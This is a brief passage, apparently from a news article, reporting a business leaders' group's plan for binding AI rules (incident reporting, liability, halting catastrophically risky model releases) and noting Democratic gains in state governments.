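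Pressure for binding rules also came from outside Congress. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, published a plan that would require incident reporting, set liability rules and let the government halt the release of models that pose catastrophic risks. States may act on such ideas first. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments.
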